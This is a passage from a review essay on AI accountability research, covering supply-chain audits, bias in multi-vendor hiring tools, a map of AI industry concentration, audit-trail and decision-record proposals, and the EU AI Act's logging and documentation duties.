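The average was higher for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when that information was in the user's message.

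A second experiment used 40 scenarios in which models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, rankings differed more from those produced without any identity when the user's identity was stated in the system prompt than when it was stated in the user's message. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the larger models showed the opposite pattern.

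The two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the description. This extra instruction may explain part of the difference in results. The results still support the 2023 claim that one company's contribution can change a system's behaviour in ways that others cannot trace. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so they did not test what companies in a working supply chain can see. The results are also limited to six models from 2024.

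In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) extended the argument to auditing. They use "cascade" for the combined effect of components that feed into one another. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Each component may have worked as intended, but together they turned a moment of stress into a high-priority case.

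Neumann and Singh surveyed the literature and found that audits of language models mostly examine either the model and its individual components or the finished application from the outside. An audit of separate components could miss the chatbot's overreaction, while an audit of the finished application might detect it without showing where it came from. Publishing a model's weights solves only part of the problem, because the software around the model may remain hidden. AI agents make auditing harder because they may choose their tools during a task and assemble a new chain each time.

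The paper reports no experiment and does not estimate how often separate audits miss a harm. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews work by auditors who do examine connections. It distinguishes audits of the links between a system's components, between a system and its surroundings, and between several AI systems.

### The case of hiring software

Hiring is a useful test case because companies often combine tools from several vendors and some governments already regulate the result. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, searched three research databases and analysed the EU AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's AI Act. They point out that a program that reads CVs, another that ranks them and an employer's cut-off score may exclude a group when combined, even if each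 looks fair alone.

They describe four resulting difficulties, which they call "convolutions". In evaluation convolution, testing the components separately misses the bias. In attribution convolution, nobody can tell which component or decision caused it. In remediation convolution, the employer is legally required to correct the problem, but only the vendor can change the software. In accountability convolution, no party has both the visibility and the control needed to make the whole system fair.

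New York's law requires employers to obtain annual bias audits and publish summaries, but it places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. This fits the 2023 paper's warning about placing duties on the wrong party, although employers may have had other reasons for not posting the reports.

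They also make the stronger claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. Their evidence does not establish this. In the fictional case they use to illustrate it, the vendor refuses to join a wider audit, so the case shows what happens without cooperation. They themselves recommend audits of the whole system, but have not tried them out.

### Consolidation and visibility

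The 2023 paper supported its claim about consolidation with examples and earlier research. In a 2023 University of Cambridge interview with Cobbe and Singh, *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?*, Cobbe said that only a very small number of companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, could develop or run advanced AI.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure such connections in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched Google month by month for news, press releases and company blogs published between November 2022 and October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The filtered map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Of the 50 relationships they reviewed by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, could not verify four because the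 sources were unavailable, and found one error, an established deal marked as proposed.

Google had the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981), Anthropic (771) and Amazon (522). The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of relationships. By the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' shares, the network of 3,677 companies was as concentrated as one with 51 companies of equal size. The 740 companies in computing and hardware were as concentrated as about 18 of equal size.

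These results fit the claim of consolidation but suggest that a focus on three cloud companies is too narrow. Nvidia makes chips, and when Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they were, the chip manufacturer TSMC came first. But all 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 that the researchers had searched for by name, which they acknowledge skews the rankings. They also counted publicly reported relationships rather than measuring sales or control.

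It is less clear whether concentration is increasing. Cen and colleagues say that it is, because the share of the best-connected tenth and a measure of inequality both rose. But the equivalent number of equal-sized companies also rose, and by that measure the network became less concentrated. The OpenAI example is also dated. The map includes a report that OpenAI now offers its models through Google's cloud, and an April 2026 article described its partnership with Microsoft as no longer exclusive. OpenAI and Microsoft still appeared together in all 48 months, much as the 2023 paper's argument implies for an established pair.

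The map also qualifies the claim about visibility, since outsiders reconstructed thousands of links from public documents. A letting company could use it to find out which cloud companies its app maker's suppliers deal with, but not which of them handled a particular tenant's message. The map also leaves out private deals. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on models, cloud services and open-source software outside their control, which makes provenance hard to trace. That supports the idea of a horizon but doesn't show where it lies. Researchers could locate it by asking each company in a working chain to name its suppliers' suppliers, then comparing the answers with the contracts.

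## Uptake in auditing research and in debate on the EU AI Act

Singh's group wrote its proposals for engineers, auditors and regulators to use. Some outside researchers have cited them as background or borrowed a concept, and one has tried to fill in a part that the group left open. The EU AI Act has made some record-keeping compulsory. Its requirements overlap with the group's recommendations, but this does not show that lawmakers drew on the group's work.

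### Parallel work on auditing

Auditing researchers were already developing similar ideas. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight co-authors published a framework for audits inside companies in January 2020, a year before the reviewability paper. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* is even closer to reviewability. Kroll argues that an account of a system must establish how and why people built it, as well as how it worked. The paper collects requirements for software from policy documents around the world and compares them with the available tools to find gaps. Kroll released it in January 2021, and it appeared at the same conference as the reviewability paper, so the two are probably independent answers to the same problem.

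*AI auditing* (2024), by Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed and colleagues, covers audits by regulators, law firms, journalists and campaigners as well as academics. Its 190 references include Wieringa's review but nothing by Cobbe or Singh. One likely reason is that reviewability helps an auditor only if the organisation keeps good records and hands them over, and many of these auditors work outside the organisations they audit. Reporters at The Markup, for example, didn't need companies' internal records to find credit card adverts on Facebook that advertisers had targeted by age, and the US standards institute NIST doesn't need them to run its own tests of facial recognition software.

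*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which shares an author with that paper, proposes a tamper-evident internal log that stores management decisions next to technical events. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions it had received and who had approved them. Today this information is often scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and emails. The researchers have published software that writes it into a single record.

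Ojewale and colleagues' design is similar in spirit to reviewability but draws little on it directly. They cite the reviewability paper, together with Kroll's, for the general argument that traceability makes accountability workable. They divide the process into pretraining, adaptation, deployment and monitoring rather than using the reviewability paper's four stages. The 2023 supply-chain paper, which they also cite, influences their design more directly, because they specify shared identifiers that would let several companies connect their logs. They leave to future research how auditors use such logs and whether the logs change anyone's behaviour.

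### Ten questions for a decision record

The closest engagement with reviewability is *Record Sufficiency* by Brandes (2026), an independent researcher in Germany. Brandes describes reviewability as the earlier work nearest in purpose and asks what format the records should have, a question that Cobbe, Lee and Singh left to future guidance. Brandes answers it for records of a single decision on a matter that was open to dispute.

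Brandes wants a single record, made when the decision is issued, to be enough for a reader who has only that record and the items it cites. The reader should be able to explain the decision, see what it may and may not be relied on for, work it out again, and challenge it. Under reviewability, by contrast, an investigator generally gathers information from several stages of a process. Brandes uses a removal test to derive ten questions for the record to answer from these four uses. A question belongs on the list if a reader with answers to only the other nine would be unable to do at least one of the four things.

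Software can only partly check whether a record is adequate. If a bank's record gives "lending policy" as the rule behind a refusal, software can confirm that the entry exists, but a reader has to judge whether it is specific enough, and only outside evidence can show whether the bank applied that policy. Brandes tested this limit on 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect. A standard format check caught every copy that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the means of challenge were all blank. A false record passes all four checks that Brandes designed. Brandes cites the group's accountability capture survey, in which some respondents described colleagues falsifying records, as the reason for treating truth as a separate requirement.

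Brandes then examined records that companies produce under an existing law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms that restrict content to submit their reasons to a public database. The database format covers four of the ten questions in full, two in part and four not at all. For example, it has no field for how to challenge the decision, although the notice sent to the user must explain this. Of 25 statements, each from a different platform, only two used free text to address any of the four missing questions, and 18 had no free text on why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it, with only Brandes checking the coding. Still, the results suggest that companies can fill in a compulsory form without giving a reviewer much information.

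Brandes extends the group's method, but no organisation has tried the ten questions in practice. The lack of practical trials was also the main gap in the evidence for reviewability.

### Reception of the supply-chain paper

The 2023 paper's concept of the supply chain was easier for other researchers to adopt. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) shifts the focus of a 2021 framework from the company developing an application to the supply chain, and cites Cobbe, Veale and Singh for the change.

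Percy and d'Avila Garcez draw a more hopeful conclusion from it, however. In their scheme, each company answers for its own contribution, and assurance passes along the chain through documents, certificates and contracts. Neumann and Singh's chatbot example is a reason to doubt this, because the harm comes from combining components that may each work as intended. The scheme also includes continuous monitoring of results, which might catch such a case. Percy and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical surveillance system but have not tested the scheme.

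The paper was also reviewed on Jotwell, a website where academics recommend recent legal research. The reviewer wrote that most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that somebody has the power to control the system. According to the reviewer, the paper upends this assumption because it may be impossible to identify which company or combination of companies caused a given output. The reviewer's only criticism was of the number of italics, but Jotwell exists to publish praise, so the review is weak evidence of the paper's standing.

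The reviewer adds that law has dealt with shared responsibility before. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim full compensation from any one of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost. Market-share liability divides the cost among companies in proportion to their sales when nobody can prove whose product did the harm. Such rules could compensate a victim even if the accountability horizon hides who did what, but they would not reveal how to prevent the next failure. The reviewer also warns that rules aimed at the largest providers could shield them from new competitors.

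David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus also studied accountability along AI supply chains. Their article came out in January 2023, some months before the group's paper, and Ojewale and colleagues cite the two together.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

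The logging rule is short. In the European Commission's *Article 12*, an official online copy of the text, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. Only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place, does the article list what the system must log:

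- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the test results. The word "datasheets", which Gebru and colleagues used, appears in the annex that lists these contents, but "reviewability" and "decision provenance" do not.

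Companies do not have to comply with the logging rule yet. They must do so from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the text. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so it is too early to tell how companies will interpret the rule or how strictly regulators will enforce it.

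Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. In December 2025, VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, reported in *EU AI Act* (2025) that two relevant standards were still drafts. The European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to the international one, ISO/IEC DIS 24970, which covers AI system logging. According to VDE, the international draft calls for log entries linked to design decisions, data flows and governance controls. Systems would log routine operation, automated checks and interventions by people. This comes closer to decision provenance than Article 12 does, but the draft leaves the format open, so two companies could follow it and still produce logs that an investigator cannot easily combine.

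### The Act compared with reviewability

The table sets the Act's duties for high-risk systems against the four stages of reviewability.

| Stage | What the Act requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Provider documents the intended purpose; public bodies and some companies assess the effects on fundamental rights before use | The deployer's reasons for buying the system and choosing its supplier |
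| Model building | Provider documents design choices, training data and tests | Little, but the documentation is for authorities, not the people affected |
| Decision-making | System logs events; provider and deployer keep the logs | For most systems, any explicit duty to log what an employee did with the output |
| Investigation | Authorities can demand documents and logs; people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation | A general duty to record who received which records |

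The Act comes closest to reviewability in its requirements for model building, which was also the focus of earlier documentation research. It requires less in the areas the group had tried to add. In the hypothetical loan refusal, the model's provider would have to document the main design choices because credit scoring is a high-risk use. The bank would not have to record why it trusted the supplier of its credit data, and Article 12 does not clearly require a log of whether the employee read the file before confirming the refusal.

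The right to an explanation fits the group's view better than its name suggests. As Brandes notes, Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions to learn how the organisation used the AI system to decide and what the decision was mainly based on. An applicant turned down by a bank could therefore ask what part the software played, and the bank could not answer fully by describing only the model.

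*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Such logs lack records of human involvement, and many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. The paper proposes logging at least six things: transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual role, points at which a person checked the system, attempts to correct mistakes, signs of what an answer was based on, and the owner of the final decision.

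In hiring, such a log could show whether a recruiter rejected a candidate after reading the application or just accepted the software's ranking. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. These examples show why the extra records would be useful, but they don't establish that the law requires them, and a regulator could read "events relevant for" monitoring more narrowly. Recording each human check would also recreate the problems found in the accountability capture survey, because staff who know their checks are logged may carry them out for the sake of the record.

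### Responsibility for parts that others control

In their 2023 paper, Cobbe, Veale and Singh objected that the draft Act could make a downstream user responsible for things that only the developer controls. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, a company that changed the purpose of a high-risk system replaced the original provider and took on its duties, even though the original provider might be the only company that knew how the system had been trained.

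The final Act keeps this transfer of responsibility but adds duties for the other companies. Under Article 25, the original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Separate rules require the makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

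A small firm that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2021 draft, the firm might have had to document a model it could not inspect, with no right to help from the chatbot's maker. Article 25 gives it that right, with a large exception. The maker need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to meet this condition.

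The written agreements also cover only the provider's own suppliers. They might include the company that sells the model but not the firm that labelled its training data, which could still lie beyond the accountability horizon. Many supply chains are not subject to these duties at all. The letting company's app from the earlier example would probably not count as high-risk, because sorting repair requests is not among the listed uses, even though someone could die if the app misjudged a message about gas.

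The final text therefore addresses part of the 2023 criticism, but lawmakers could have encountered the same point elsewhere. In 2022, the Brussels think tank CEPS published a paper by Alex Engler and Andrea Renda on reconciling the draft Act with the AI value chain.

### Evidence of influence on policy

The Compliant and Accountable Systems research group did try to influence regulators directly. In the group's letter of 16 March 2021, *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm*, Cobbe and Singh wrote to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which had asked for information on harmful algorithms. They told the authority that its paper concentrated on the technology, and they recommended reviewability as a way to examine the people and organisations involved as well. They cited decision provenance as one technical method that could help.

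In the letter, Cobbe and Singh also warned about faults that spread from an AI service to its customers and about reliance on a few cloud companies, and both warnings later appeared in the supply-chain paper. They added that software for detecting unfairness can give developers a false sense of security. The letter is good evidence of what the group asked for, but not of whether the authority acted on any of it.

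*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) is an explainer written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, to help policymakers divide responsibility between companies. It cites the supply-chain paper from Singh's group, under an earlier title, for background facts about the data and expertise that few companies have and about software too complex for any one person to understand. Brown also recommends that regulators require information to flow along the chain, and that customers be able to report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them. These recommendations resemble the group's ideas, but Brown does not cite the group for them.

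In November 2023 the University of Cambridge said that policymakers were using the supply-chain paper to understand AI's effects on regulation and governance, but it named no policymaker or policy document. Brown's explainer supports the weaker claim that the paper had reached people who advise policymakers.

None of these three documents connects the group with the drafting of Article 12, and the timing makes it unlikely that reviewability strongly influenced the article. The Commission had already proposed record-keeping duties for high-risk AI in a February 2020 white paper, and it published the draft Act, including an article on logs, in April 2021, weeks after the reviewability paper appeared. Decision provenance had been public since 2018 and could have reached the drafters, but showing that it did would require a drafting document that cites the group, such as a Commission impact assessment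 or a parliamentary amendment.
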